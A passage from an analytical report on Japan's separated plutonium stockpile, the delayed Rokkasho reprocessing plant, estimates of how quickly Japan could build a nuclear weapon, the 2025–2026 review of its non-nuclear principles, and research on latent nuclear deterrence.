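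The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government advisory body, compared JNFL's plan with the utilities' plans for using MOX. Its forecasts, in tonnes of plutonium, are upper limits for the last two years:

| Fiscal year | Recovered at Rokkasho | Used in reactors | Stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 1.4 | 0 | 45.0 |

So the stock would dip slightly, then start to grow as soon as Rokkasho operated for a full year. The four reactors that can burn MOX could together use about 2.1 tonnes a year, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's planning table. Even if they did, Rokkasho would add 1.1 tonnes a year to the stock at half capacity and 4.5 tonnes at full capacity. The utilities aim to have at least 12 reactors using MOX by fiscal 2030. They would have to triple the number in about four years, with the agreement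 of the host towns and prefectures, and their record gives little reason to expect that they will.

Some growth is unavoidable even if the plan works. The operators say plutonium takes about four years to get from recovery at Rokkasho, through the MOX plant that JNFL is building next door, to a power station. If Rokkasho produced 6.6 tonnes a year, about 26 tonnes would therefore be somewhere between recovery and a power station at any time. The government's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specified use, and it wants to reduce the stock. The total has not risen since 2018, but the fissile materials panel points out that this is only because Rokkasho was late.

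About 3.6 tonnes of the stock is research plutonium belonging to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the state laboratory that now runs Tokai. JAEA's *Announcement of Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) says the agency will use the material in Joyo, a small experimental fast reactor, after it restarts. In April 2026 JAEA postponed the restart for the second time, and Jiji Press reported that JAEA would not name a new date before the end of the year.

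### The official case for reprocessing

How Japan ended up with this plutonium is fairly easy to understand, but it is much harder to see why the country would want a plant to make more when it cannot use the 44 tonnes it already has.

The government justifies reprocessing mainly on grounds of energy security. Japan has few energy resources and buys most of its uranium processing abroad, in a market where Russia had 38% of enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the white paper. Reprocessing would let Japan use some of the fuel twice. According to the white paper, it would also cut the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter, and the time the waste stays more hazardous than natural uranium from roughly 100,000 years to 8,000. The white paper puts the cost of reprocessing and making MOX at about 5% of the total cost of nuclear electricity, which would be reasonable if recycling delivered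 those benefits.

Energy security explains the programme's origins well, but not what Japan is doing now. The white paper estimates that a tonne of spent fuel yields about 100 kg of MOX fuel and 130 kg of recycled uranium fuel, so one round of recycling replaces less than a quarter of the original fuel. Plutonium improves energy security only if reactors can burn it, and Japan already owns enough for decades at the present rate of use, most of it stored overseas. A government worried mainly about fuel supplies could use that first, or stockpile uranium, which is easier to store and which every Japanese reactor can use. The waste argument has a similar weakness, because spent MOX fuel is also waste until it is reprocessed, and Japan's plans for reprocessing it have got no further than a demonstration in France.

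### Aomori and the full fuel pools

A more pressing reason to keep Rokkasho going is that officials have nowhere else to put the spent fuel. Yamaguchi, in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (2026), an Associated Press report, writes that Japan is restarting reactors while it runs out of storage space and has no workable plan for permanent disposal.

In April 1985 Aomori's governor agreed to host a reprocessing plant, a uranium enrichment plant and a burial site for low-level waste. Gensuikin notes that an industrial development scheme at Rokkasho had just failed. Aomori accepted spent fuel as raw material for the reprocessing plant, not as waste. In a 1998 memorandum, JNFL promised the prefecture and the village that if reprocessing became seriously difficult, it would take measures including removing the fuel. Cancelling the plant could therefore force the utilities to take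 thousands of tonnes of spent fuel back to power stations that have little room for it, and some reactors might have to shut down.

In 2012, while the Japanese government was drawing up a plan to end nuclear power by the 2030s, Rokkasho's village assembly declared that the spent fuel stored there would have to be removed if the government abandoned reprocessing. The strategy that ministers published that September kept reprocessing. Energy security is a poor explanation for that decision, because a country closing its reactors would soon have had no use for the plutonium.

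Kansai Electric faces the same pressure in Fukui, where it has promised the prefecture that it will move its spent fuel elsewhere. Its roadmap relies on Rokkasho, on an interim store that it hopes to open around 2030, and on shipments to France from fiscal 2027. The utilities describe the French shipments as research into reprocessing spent MOX, but Matsukubo considers the research a cover for emptying pools that are almost full. The planned quantities support that view, since the utilities would send about 20 tonnes of spent MOX and some 380 tonnes of ordinary spent fuel.

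On this explanation, the project has survived nearly thirty years of delay because cancelling it would bring JNFL's promise into force, while another delay leaves the fuel where it is. But instead of reprocessing, utilities with full pools can keep older spent fuel for decades in dry casks, which are large sealed containers that need no water. One such store opened at the Ikata power station in July 2025, and the NRA has approved others at Takahama, Mihama and Onagawa. The obstacle is partly political, since host communities fear that a temporary store will become permanent if the fuel has nowhere to go. Neither the promise to Aomori nor the full pools can explain why Japan chose reprocessing in the 1950s, long before it had any spent fuel to store.

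### Institutions that find it hard to stop

The political scientist Sung Chull Kim puts more weight on the organisations involved. In *Critical Juncture and Nuclear-Power Dependence in Japan* (2017), he argues that conservative politicians, engineers and power companies worked together for sixty years towards a full fuel cycle, each for their own reasons. He says their expertise in one technology crowded out the alternatives, which he calls a "competency trap".

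The way Japan pays for Rokkasho makes the project even harder to abandon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) explains that utilities owe a reprocessing fee each year on the spent fuel they have just produced, and pass the cost on to their customers. JNFL therefore bears little of the cost of its own delays. According to the same article, the project combines technologies from several companies, and the regulator complained in 2023 that JNFL did not understand its own permit well enough to check the plant's design. A company that paid for its own delays might have fixed these problems sooner or given up.

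Momentum can be too easy an explanation, because it fits any programme that has not yet ended. Japan did close Tokai and Monju, so its institutions can end nuclear projects. Other countries with a similar start have also avoided a stockpile. German utilities, for example, also sent spent fuel to Britain and France, and Germany now reports 0.0 tonnes of separated plutonium. The explanation therefore needs a more specific cause alongside momentum. The arrangement with Aomori is the best candidate, since neither Tokai nor Monju was holding most of the country's surplus spent fuel.

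### The weapons option

Some people suspect that Japan keeps its plutonium so that it could build nuclear weapons. Their best evidence comes from the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear tests and while Japan was deciding whether to join the NPT. A government-commissioned study concluded in 1968 that Japan could build a small number of bombs without much difficulty. In 1969 foreign ministry officials wrote a secret paper on the prerequisites of Japan's foreign policy. It advised Japan not to make nuclear weapons but to preserve the ability to make them, whatever pressure other countries applied. The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun revealed the paper in 1994, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed* reported the story abroad.

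Other records from the same year show that this was more than one author's idea. In February 1969 Japanese diplomats met West German counterparts in Hakone and, according to German documents, hinted that Japan might acquire nuclear arms. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010) describes a report in which the ministry effectively acknowledged the talks. In September the foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, told the Soviet premier that Japan could arm itself with nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to. According to the Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in 69* (2007), he was resisting Soviet pressure to join the NPT, which Tokyo feared would hamper its civilian industry.

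Politicians have occasionally made the link in public since then. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, then an opposition party leader, said the plutonium at Japan's power stations was enough for several thousand warheads. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who became prime minister in 2024, argued for keeping nuclear power partly because it would allow Japan to make warheads fairly quickly, which he saw as a tacit deterrent. He said he did not want Japan to build them.

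All this is good evidence that influential people have valued the option of building weapons, but much weaker evidence that Japan built up its stockpile to have that option. The fuel-cycle plan was more than ten years old by 1969, and the foreign ministry's paper was internal guidance, not a cabinet decision. Ozawa and Ishiba were describing a capability that already existed. The stock also looks poorly suited to a weapons reserve. A government that wanted one would need a few hundred kilograms at home, and would have little reason to own 34 tonnes in Britain and France or to spend three decades failing to open its main plant.

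A defender of the theory could reply that the tonnage doesn't matter, because the weapons option depends on having the plants and the skilled people. That version is harder to refute but predicts less, since any country with a fuel cycle would fit it. The theory could be tested if Aomori released JNFL from its promise and the utilities found enough room for their spent fuel elsewhere. If the government still insisted on running Rokkasho, with decades of unused plutonium in store, the weapons explanation would look much stronger.

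Jacques Hymans argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) that a country is less likely to start a weapons project if its nuclear policy has many entrenched "veto players", people or institutions that must agree to any change. In Japan these include ministries, utilities and prefectural governors, so leaders who wanted a weapon might not easily get one. But the same veto players also make it hard to close Rokkasho. Japan can therefore remain close to a weapon for decades without any government having decided that it should.

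## How far Japan is from a weapon

Published estimates of the time Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from six months to five years. The people who made them often counted different things, and they disagree about whether Japan could use the plutonium it already has.

### What Japan has and what it lacks

Japan already has the fissile material, with 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil. Its engineers have run enrichment and reprocessing plants, its manufacturers do many kinds of high-precision work, and it launches satellites on its own rockets. In 1994 Prime Minister Tsutomu Hata told reporters that Japan certainly had the capability to possess nuclear weapons but had not made them.

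According to *Japan's Nuclear Future*, a 2009 report by the US Congressional Research Service, Japan appeared to lack people with experience of bomb design, reliable delivery vehicles, a system for protecting classified information, and an intelligence programme that could hide and protect the weapons from a first strike. Some analysts think Japan would need at least one nuclear test, but the crowded island nation has no obvious place to hold one. A 1995 study by Japan's Defense Agency called the cost of building the infrastructure "exorbitant".

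Most of that list still holds. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the French institute Ifri, writes that Japan has not fully mastered several technologies essential to making a weapon, including metallurgy and warhead miniaturization. Japan's means of delivery have changed most. In March 2026 it deployed its first upgraded Type 12 missiles, which should reach more than 1,000 km, and finished adapting a destroyer to fire American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Both missiles carry conventional warheads and would be useful for a nuclear force only once Japan had a nuclear warhead that fitted them. Albessard adds that Japan has not worked out when in a conflict it would use even the conventional missiles, or how it would coordinate with American forces. To command nuclear weapons, Japan would have to settle much harder questions of the same kind.

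How much these gaps matter depends on what Japan tried to build. A single crude device needs fissile material, a design and the parts. It might be too heavy for a missile, and its makers might not be sure it would work. A usable arsenal needs a number of dependable warheads, the means to deliver them, and a good chance that some would survive an enemy's attack. It also needs a chain of command that can order their use and prevent accidental use. The Congressional Research Service makes the same distinction, and few of its sources doubted that Japan could make a handful of weapons if it spent the money.

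Japan would break the NPT by building its first device, so other governments watch for that. But a first device would do little to protect Japan from China or North Korea, and might well put the country in more danger until the rest of the force was ready.

### Why the estimates range from months to years

The most quoted estimate, six months, has the least support. In *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control scholar, looked for its origin and found journalists and experts repeating it without evidence. He traced one variant, "183 days", to an unnamed official in a 1995 Japanese magazine article, but began to wonder whether the article existed. An older source appears in a later post on the blog (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). The writer Richard Halloran mentioned in passing that one Japanese strategic thinker had told him, first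 in 1976, that Japan was "N minus six months", meaning six months from a bomb after a political decision.

US intelligence agencies have given two quite different estimates. A 1967 National Intelligence Estimate said Japan would need three to five years and $500 million to $600 million to build a warhead that could go on a ballistic missile. In a 1999 primer on future threats, quoted in *Japan's Nuclear Options* (Kerr 2007), the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Germany and Japan could each develop a nuclear warhead "within a year" of deciding to. Japan had learned a lot and separated a good deal of plutonium in those 32 years, so a shorter estimate is not surprising. But the quoted sentence gives no reasoning, and it applies the same figure to two rather different countries.

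The best-known long estimate comes from an internal Japanese government study that the newspaper Sankei Shimbun described in December 2006. The study, finished that September, put the minimum at three to five years. According to AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006), the experts thought the work would take hundreds of engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen (then about $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion) "just for the prototype" of a small warhead. AFP noted that this contradicted officials, who had been saying since North Korea's nuclear test that October that Japan could arm itself quickly but chose not to. Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006) records that the government denied the study existed, so everyone who cites it is relying on a newspaper's summary.

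A more recent estimate falls in between. In August 2025, Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at an American think tank, said Japan could build a device small enough for a missile within a couple of years (Defense Priorities, *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable*, 2025).

| Estimate | Time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Estimate, 1967 | 3 to 5 years | A warhead for a ballistic missile |
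| "N minus six months", from 1976 | 6 months | A nuclear weapon of no stated kind |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | Within 1 year | A nuclear warhead |
| Japanese government study, reported in 2006 | At least 3 to 5 years | A prototype of a small warhead |
| Kavanagh, 2025 | About 2 years | A device small enough for a missile |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different devices, as the last column shows. The two longest are for a warhead that is small or fits a missile, while the shortest is for any device that explodes. Lewis says that Japan is not six months from a bomb and never has been. He is right that nobody has backed up the six-month figure. But he argues for a longer estimate mainly because of the difficulty of building a missile warhead and the quality of the plutonium, and the first reason does not apply to a crude device that a government only wants to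 test or announce.

Different endpoints don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Japanese experts both gave estimates for a warhead, but one figure is at least three times the other. The most likely reason is that the Japanese experts assumed Japan would have to make new plutonium first.

Building a complete arsenal, with its forces and command system, would take longer than any of the five estimates, which don't cover it.

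### Can Japan use the plutonium it has?

Almost all of Japan's plutonium comes from ordinary power reactors. Fuel stays in these reactors for a long time, which increases the share of its plutonium made up of isotopes (variants of the same element) that weapon designers prefer to avoid. According to the Congressional Research Service, weapon-grade plutonium is about 93% fissile and reactor-grade about 65%.

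Some people in Japan argue that this makes the stockpile useless for bombs, most clearly in the study that Sankei described. Reuters' *Nuclear warhead would take Japan 3-5 yrs* (2006) reports that the study's experts found the fuel on hand suitable for a power station but not a weapon. They said Japan would need a different type of reactor, moderated by graphite, and a way to reprocess its fuel. According to the summary in Lewis (2006), *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes*, using plutonium from ordinary reactors is impossible and expanding the enrichment plant is unrealistic. Lewis also cites two researchers at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, who ruled out power-reactor plutonium in 2003 and likewise concluded that Japan was far from a weapon.

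The US government's published position is the opposite. The Energy Department has disclosed that in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. Citing that test, the Congressional Research Service says that such plutonium is more difficult to use but potentially directly usable in weapons once separated from spent fuel. Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the first American hydrogen bomb, went further in a 1998 paper, whose title says that reactor-grade plutonium can make "powerful and reliable" weapons.

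The evidence favours the American position that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb, because a successful test counts for more than an argument that it's impossible. However, American officials used "reactor-grade" more loosely in 1962 than they do now, so the test material may have been better suited to weapons than what Japan holds. One explosion is also weak evidence of how dependable a whole stock of warheads would be. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg planning figure to reactor-grade and weapon-grade plutonium.

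The Japanese experts may still have been right about what a government would choose. Lewis suggests that an official asking for billions of yen and a change in national policy would want good material and a warhead engineered to match its missile. A commentator can more easily assume that someone would make do with reactor fuel. So the two sides are partly answering different questions, one about the weapon Japan would want and the other about the weapon it could build quickly. Anyone planning for a sudden breakout has to answer the second. A 2015 Carnegie Endowment study similarly called the plutonium weapon-usable but judged it highly unlikely that Japan would use it in a weapon.

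### Warning time

The number of months matters to other governments because of what they could do in them. In the terms introduced earlier:

warning time = breakout time − detection time

Detection time runs from a state's decision to build a weapon until outsiders find out. Warning time runs from then until the weapon is finished. Leaving a state so close to a weapon is safe only if the warning time is longer than outsiders need to respond.

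Suppose, using invented numbers, that other governments discover the decision after three months and need nine more to agree on pressure and make it work. If breakout takes 36 months, the low end of the Japanese study, they have 33 months of warning, enough for three attempts. If breakout takes six months, they have three months of warning, and the weapon exists six months before their response is complete. Better inspection would not be enough then, because even instant detection would leave six months for a nine-month response. They would have to make breakout slower or respond faster. A breakout time of one year, the target negotiators set for Iran, would give them exactly the nine months they need.

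Even a state with a long breakout time may give little warning, because when it is detected depends on the order in which it does the work. If a government left its safeguarded plutonium alone until everything else was ready, IAEA inspectors, who track nuclear material, might have nothing to report for years. The government could then turn the plutonium into weapon parts in less than a month, which is how quickly inspectors aim to notice that it is missing.

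Safeguards alone therefore cannot warn Japan's neighbours that it is acquiring the weapons skills it lacks. Someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, a newspaper or an unhappy official, would have to notice the work. That seems likely in Japan's case. Albessard finds it inconceivable that Japan could run such a programme without China, North Korea or Russia finding out. The project would need hundreds of engineers in a country with a free press, and even the 2006 study reached a newspaper within about three months of its completion. A small team working only on paper would be much harder to spot, so the detection time is the most uncertain term in the formula.

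The warning period would also be dangerous for Japan, because its rivals would know a bomb was coming before Japan had one. Albessard argues that deciding to build one would therefore make the country less secure. A latent state that needs several years to build a weapon is easier for others to stop, so it has less reason to try.

### Law, opinion and the American alliance

The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 forbids a nuclear weapons programme by limiting research, development and use of atomic energy to peaceful purposes, but it is an ordinary statute that parliament could amend. Article 9 of the constitution renounces war, but cabinets since 1957 have held that it would allow nuclear weapons for self-defence. In 2002 Yasuo Fukuda, then the government's chief spokesman and later prime minister, said that circumstances and public opinion could one day require Japan to have them.

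The three non-nuclear principles commit Japan not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let anyone bring them into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced them in 1967, and parliament endorsed them in a resolution in 1971. They have great political weight but are not law. Albessard writes that successive governments of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has ruled Japan for most of the period since, refused to make them law so that they would not overshadow the country's reliance on American nuclear weapons. Sato presented them as one part of a policy that also included protection by the United States.

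The practical barriers are probably stronger than these legal ones. Japan imports its uranium under agreements that limit the material to peaceful use. The agreement with the United States, in force since 1988, lets Washington demand the return of what it supplied, and of plutonium produced with it, if Japan violates its safeguards agreement. The Congressional Research Service expected a weapons programme to cut Japan's power stations off from foreign uranium and enrichment. Suppliers would be no more willing to sell if Japan left the NPT on three months' notice, and the service thought withdrawal would probably bring UN sanctions as well.

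Public opinion firmly supports the present policy. In an Asahi Shimbun poll of April 2026, 75% of people wanted to maintain the three non-nuclear principles and 21% wanted to revise them. Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* reports a poll from that August, in which 76% favored upholding them and 77% opposed sharing control of American nuclear weapons. A 2023 result that Albessard cites was closer, with 46% for keeping all three principles and 39% for revising the one against bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. The answer options offered may account for much of that difference. In another 2023 survey, 85% wanted to keep American nuclear protection, so the public is not against nuclear deterrence as such.

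The Congressional Research Service judges that that protection is perhaps the most important reason Japan has not built a bomb. Two secret Japanese studies, one from 1968 to 1970 and the other from 1995, concluded that Japan should go on relying on the United States and that its own weapons would endanger the relationship. The reasoning has not changed much. Nishida argues in *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan* that if Washington objected, Japan could lose much of its current protection before it had a replacement. But Japan controls this barrier less than any other. If its leaders stopped believing in the American promise, the main argument in both studies would no longer hold, and Albessard reports that doubts have grown since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

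### The review of the non-nuclear principles

Those doubts are behind a debate that most Japanese governments would have avoided. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, is revising the country's three main security documents, including the National Security Strategy. The current strategy, from 2022, says that Japan's policy of keeping the three non-nuclear principles will not change. Takaichi, then a minister, objected to that sentence, as she revealed in a 2024 book. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, the debate began when she avoided saying in November 2025 whether the new documents would keep the principles.

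The following month a senior official who advises Takaichi on security caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Then in July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said on an online news programme that nuclear weapons were "one topic we cannot avoid". Johnson (2026), in *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, notes that serving cabinet ministers rarely raise the subject. Koizumi asked for a discussion without taboos but, unlike the official, did not call for a Japanese bomb. He cited France's decision to expand its nuclear forces and Finland's decision to allow nuclear weapons on its territory.

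The proposals have been narrower than the argument around them. In October Takaichi told parliament that Japan still upheld its three non-nuclear principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By early November, according to Kyodo's sources cited in Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), the leading option was to keep all three principles and add an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. Xinhua is China's state news agency and hardly neutral about Japan, but in these articles it is relaying reports from Japanese newspapers and the Kyodo agency.

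The idea dates back to at least 2010, when Katsuya Okada, foreign minister while the LDP was out of power, addressed it in parliament. He said that if Japan's security ever depended on a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain itself to the public. Takaichi's government was leaning towards putting the substance of that statement into the documents, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). But Okada was describing a decision that a future cabinet might have to make under pressure. With a written exception, allies and rivals would know in advance that Japan was prepared to allow such a visit.

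The LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, began working-level talks on the documents on 10 November. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) lists nuclear-powered submarines among the main issues. Such submarines would test the Basic Act's restriction to peaceful purposes. The government was also considering whether to delete a reference to the three principles from its rules on arms exports. Some in the ruling party doubted this was wise, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on 6 December that the government still intended to finish the revision by the end of the year.

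The proposed exception concerns American weapons. It would leave in place Japan's pledges not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, and it would give Japan no bomb designers or test site, so it would not shorten the breakout time. Albessard reads the whole debate as more an effort to strengthen the alliance than a temptation to replace it. If he is right, Japan would have less use for its own weapon if it felt better protected. The adviser's remark fits that reading less well, and Albessard thinks the fringe that agrees with the remark is slowly growing.

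## What latency brings its holder and how other states respond

Japanese diplomats advised in 1969 that the country should keep the ability to make nuclear weapons, which they assumed was worth having. Its value depends on how other governments react. They might treat a latent state more carefully, but they might also impose sanctions, arm themselves or bomb its nuclear plants.

### Three ways to deter without a bomb

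Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The state making the threat must be able to carry it out, and the opponent must think the state might. The opponent must also believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back. Without this reassurance, it has no reason to give way, because it expects to be punished either way.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might meet these conditions. He calls them deterrence by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt.

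In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons but not to use them. In 1974 the Shah of Iran reportedly said that his country would have them "without any doubt". The American ambassador understood this as a warning that Iran would not stand by if a country such as Israel or Egypt acquired nuclear weapons. A state can also direct the threat at an ally. In 1973 Spain gave the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, a study showing that it could build a bomb quickly. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) interprets this as a demand for more American protection.

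A threat merely to own weapons is fairly easy to believe, but it isn't very frightening. The harm may come years later, under a different leader, and in the meantime the opponent can use sanctions, aid or force to stop the weapons from being built. The threat also fails if the opponent has a more pressing reason to do what the threat is meant to prevent. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to make South Korea more interested in building its own bomb. It tested anyway because it was more worried about the United States, and no promise from Seoul could have changed that.

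In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which might finish a crude weapon before a long war ended, so China and North Korea might be wise to treat it as if it already had nuclear weapons. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, made a similar claim in 2005, when he said that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle.

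The threat to build and use a nuclear weapon is much more frightening but harder to believe. Any state that used one would face severe consequences, so opponents will take the threat seriously only when vital interests are at stake. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, Russia had no reason to fear a nuclear response. The time needed to build a bomb also weakens the threat. Iraq took control of Kuwait within a week in 1990. To deter a conquest that fast, the defender would have to be able to assemble a bomb in days, which Fuhrmann thinks is probably beyond any non-nuclear state today.

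Deterrence by doubt works on opponents who can't rule out that the state already has a bomb. After invading Kuwait, Saddam Hussein began a crash programme to make a crude device by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, wondered whether Iraq might use one against his troops. The coalition still attacked, and it had freed Kuwait by the end of February. Doubt worried the coalition's commander but didn't prevent the attack, so North Korea may be a better example of successful deterrence. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann suggests that this may have influenced American officials who were considering an attack in 1994.

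Doubt about whether a state has a bomb removes the problem of delay, because an opponent has to allow for an immediate nuclear reply. But to create that doubt, the state has to look as if it might be building a bomb, which gives its opponents a reason to strike first. Doubt also interferes with deterrence by proliferation, which works only if opponents believe that the state has no bomb and is content without one. Japan has given up nearly all the advantages of doubt by opening its programme to inspectors.

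Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence can work only if the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its opponents know about, and if the stakes are high. The plants shorten the time needed to build a bomb. They are also expensive and often unpopular abroad, so building them suggests that a government is serious about keeping the weapons option. He compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Each could have built a bomb in roughly the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. But Belgium had stopped reprocessing in 1974, while Argentina was working on enrichment, and other governments worried only about Argentina. If Fuhrmann is right, breakout time is an incomplete measure of a state's influence, because a capability can deter only the governments that are thinking about it.

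### What the statistics show

Successful deterrence is hard to observe because nothing happens. Researchers have therefore compared many states to see whether those with sensitive nuclear plants face fewer conflicts.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, listed the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built from 1939 to 2012, and found 241 in 31 countries. They required at least two independent sources for each plant. They counted a country without nuclear weapons as latent in any year when it had a plant running, even a small laboratory one.

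They then looked at military disputes from 1945 to 2000, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether one had started a dispute with the other, and added latency to an existing statistical model of nuclear weapons and conflict. With the other factors held at their averages, a country with latency was nearly 40% less likely to be the target. For example, a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of a dispute between two countries in a given year would fall to about 6 in 10,000. The effect remained after they accounted for active weapons programmes. But they described their findings as far from definitive, because a correlation does not show that latency prevented the disputes.

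Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between having sensitive plants and being a target in violent disputes, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions.

They also found that latent states started more disputes. Fuhrmann and Tkach had at first found something similar, with latent states 77% more likely to start one, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for whether the state was trying to build a bomb. So the greater aggression may have more to do with wanting nuclear weapons than with having the plants.

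Fuhrmann's later work classifies latent states by their apparent intentions. He calls a programme unrestrained if the leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a national priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. All other programmes are restrained, even if the government sometimes considers building a bomb. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) tests how acquiring latency affects deadly military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and the number of American troops in a country.

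In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about the research, Fuhrmann (2024) explained the test of foreign policy preferences. He measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He used difference-in-differences, which compares how a pair's voting changed after one rival acquired sensitive plants with the change over the same period in similar pairs where neither did. Comparing changes removes any lasting differences between the pairs.

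When the new latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions became 8% to 12% more similar, and this lasted for at least six years. When the programme was unrestrained, they became 10% to 32% less similar. Restrained states also had fewer international crises, their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. Deterrence was much less reliable for unrestrained states, which also risked arms races and preventive attacks meant to destroy a programme before it produced a bomb.

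### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that they measured different outcomes. A latent state might receive fewer threats and still be no safer from a serious attack, so the 2015 and 2017 studies could both be right. Votes at the United Nations are an even less direct measure of deterrence. If a latent state and its rival start voting more alike, the rival may have become more cautious, but the latent state may have changed its own position, or relations may have been improving for some other reason.

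The studies also group states differently. If restrained programmes help and unrestrained ones hurt, a study that combines them could find no effect. This is a reasonable explanation for what Mehta and Whitlark found, but it fits less well with the 2015 study, in which having an active weapons programme made no significant difference to how often a state was targeted. That study treated the programme and the plants as separate factors and did not test whether plants had a different effect in states that were trying to build a bomb, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The 2015 study may also have understated the effect of large plants by counting laboratories, which Fuhrmann now considers much less useful for deterrence.

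A harder problem is that states that built sensitive plants already differed from those that did not. Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity lead states to acquire latency, while energy needs generally do not. A state with a dangerous neighbour is likely to have more disputes whatever it builds, and one with a powerful ally may have fewer. Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison handles this better than the earlier studies, but it could still mislead if a state's relations were already changing when it built its plants. The same problem affects the finding about American troops, because a growing threat could lead an ally to build plants and Washington to send soldiers.

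The 2024 design is the most convincing of the three, but it supports only a modest claim. Fuhrmann himself expects the benefits of latency to be small and inconsistent. In his talk he called the statistics "kind of secondary" to his case studies, because the numbers do not show what rivals believed.

### Who decides whether a programme is restrained

According to the theory, a rival responds to what it thinks the latent state intends, but Fuhrmann's data record what the latent state was doing. He acknowledges this gap and says that governments vary a lot in how they see the same programme. Even officials within one government disagree, as Israel's have about Iran.

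Hindsight also affects the coding. A programme counts as unrestrained only if its leaders do not intend to turn back, and the most obvious evidence of that is whether they later did. Fuhrmann says that governments set on a bomb have rarely given up, and that many apparent reversals were hedging from the start. He may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have a reason to call a programme restrained if the government abandons it and unrestrained if it ends in a bomb or an air strike. Declassified documents can show what leaders were planning at the time, but a neighbouring government deciding how to respond does not have them. Whitlark and Mehta add that intentions may change even after outsiders have judged them correctly.

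Tristan Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that too much capability makes reassurance harder. He studied states that use the threat of building a bomb to get concessions from Washington, and found a "sweet spot" where a state has enough latency to make the threat convincing but not so much that it cannot convincingly promise to stop. Once a state can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others think it will build a bomb no matter what they offer, so they have no reason to offer anything. Volpe accepts that a nonproliferation agreement could signal restraint, but thinks a convincing signal would require too great a sacrifice by that stage.

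Fuhrmann replies that a state close to a bomb can still reassure others by joining and complying with the NPT and by avoiding work that is useful only for weapons, such as preparing a test site. He thinks being closer is an advantage as long as the state provides this reassurance, because it could carry out the punishment it threatens sooner.

Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they are trying to explain different things. Volpe studies concessions, while Fuhrmann mostly studies deterrence. A state that wants a concession has to threaten to start building a bomb and then persuade the other side that it will stop if it gets the concession, while a state that only wants to avoid being attacked can leave its programme as it is, which probably makes it easier to reassure others.

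Japan seems to support Fuhrmann's argument, since it has tonnes of plutonium and few governments expect it to build a bomb soon. But Volpe could answer that Japan still lacks experience making weapons and so has not passed his sweet spot.

### What Japan gets from its latency

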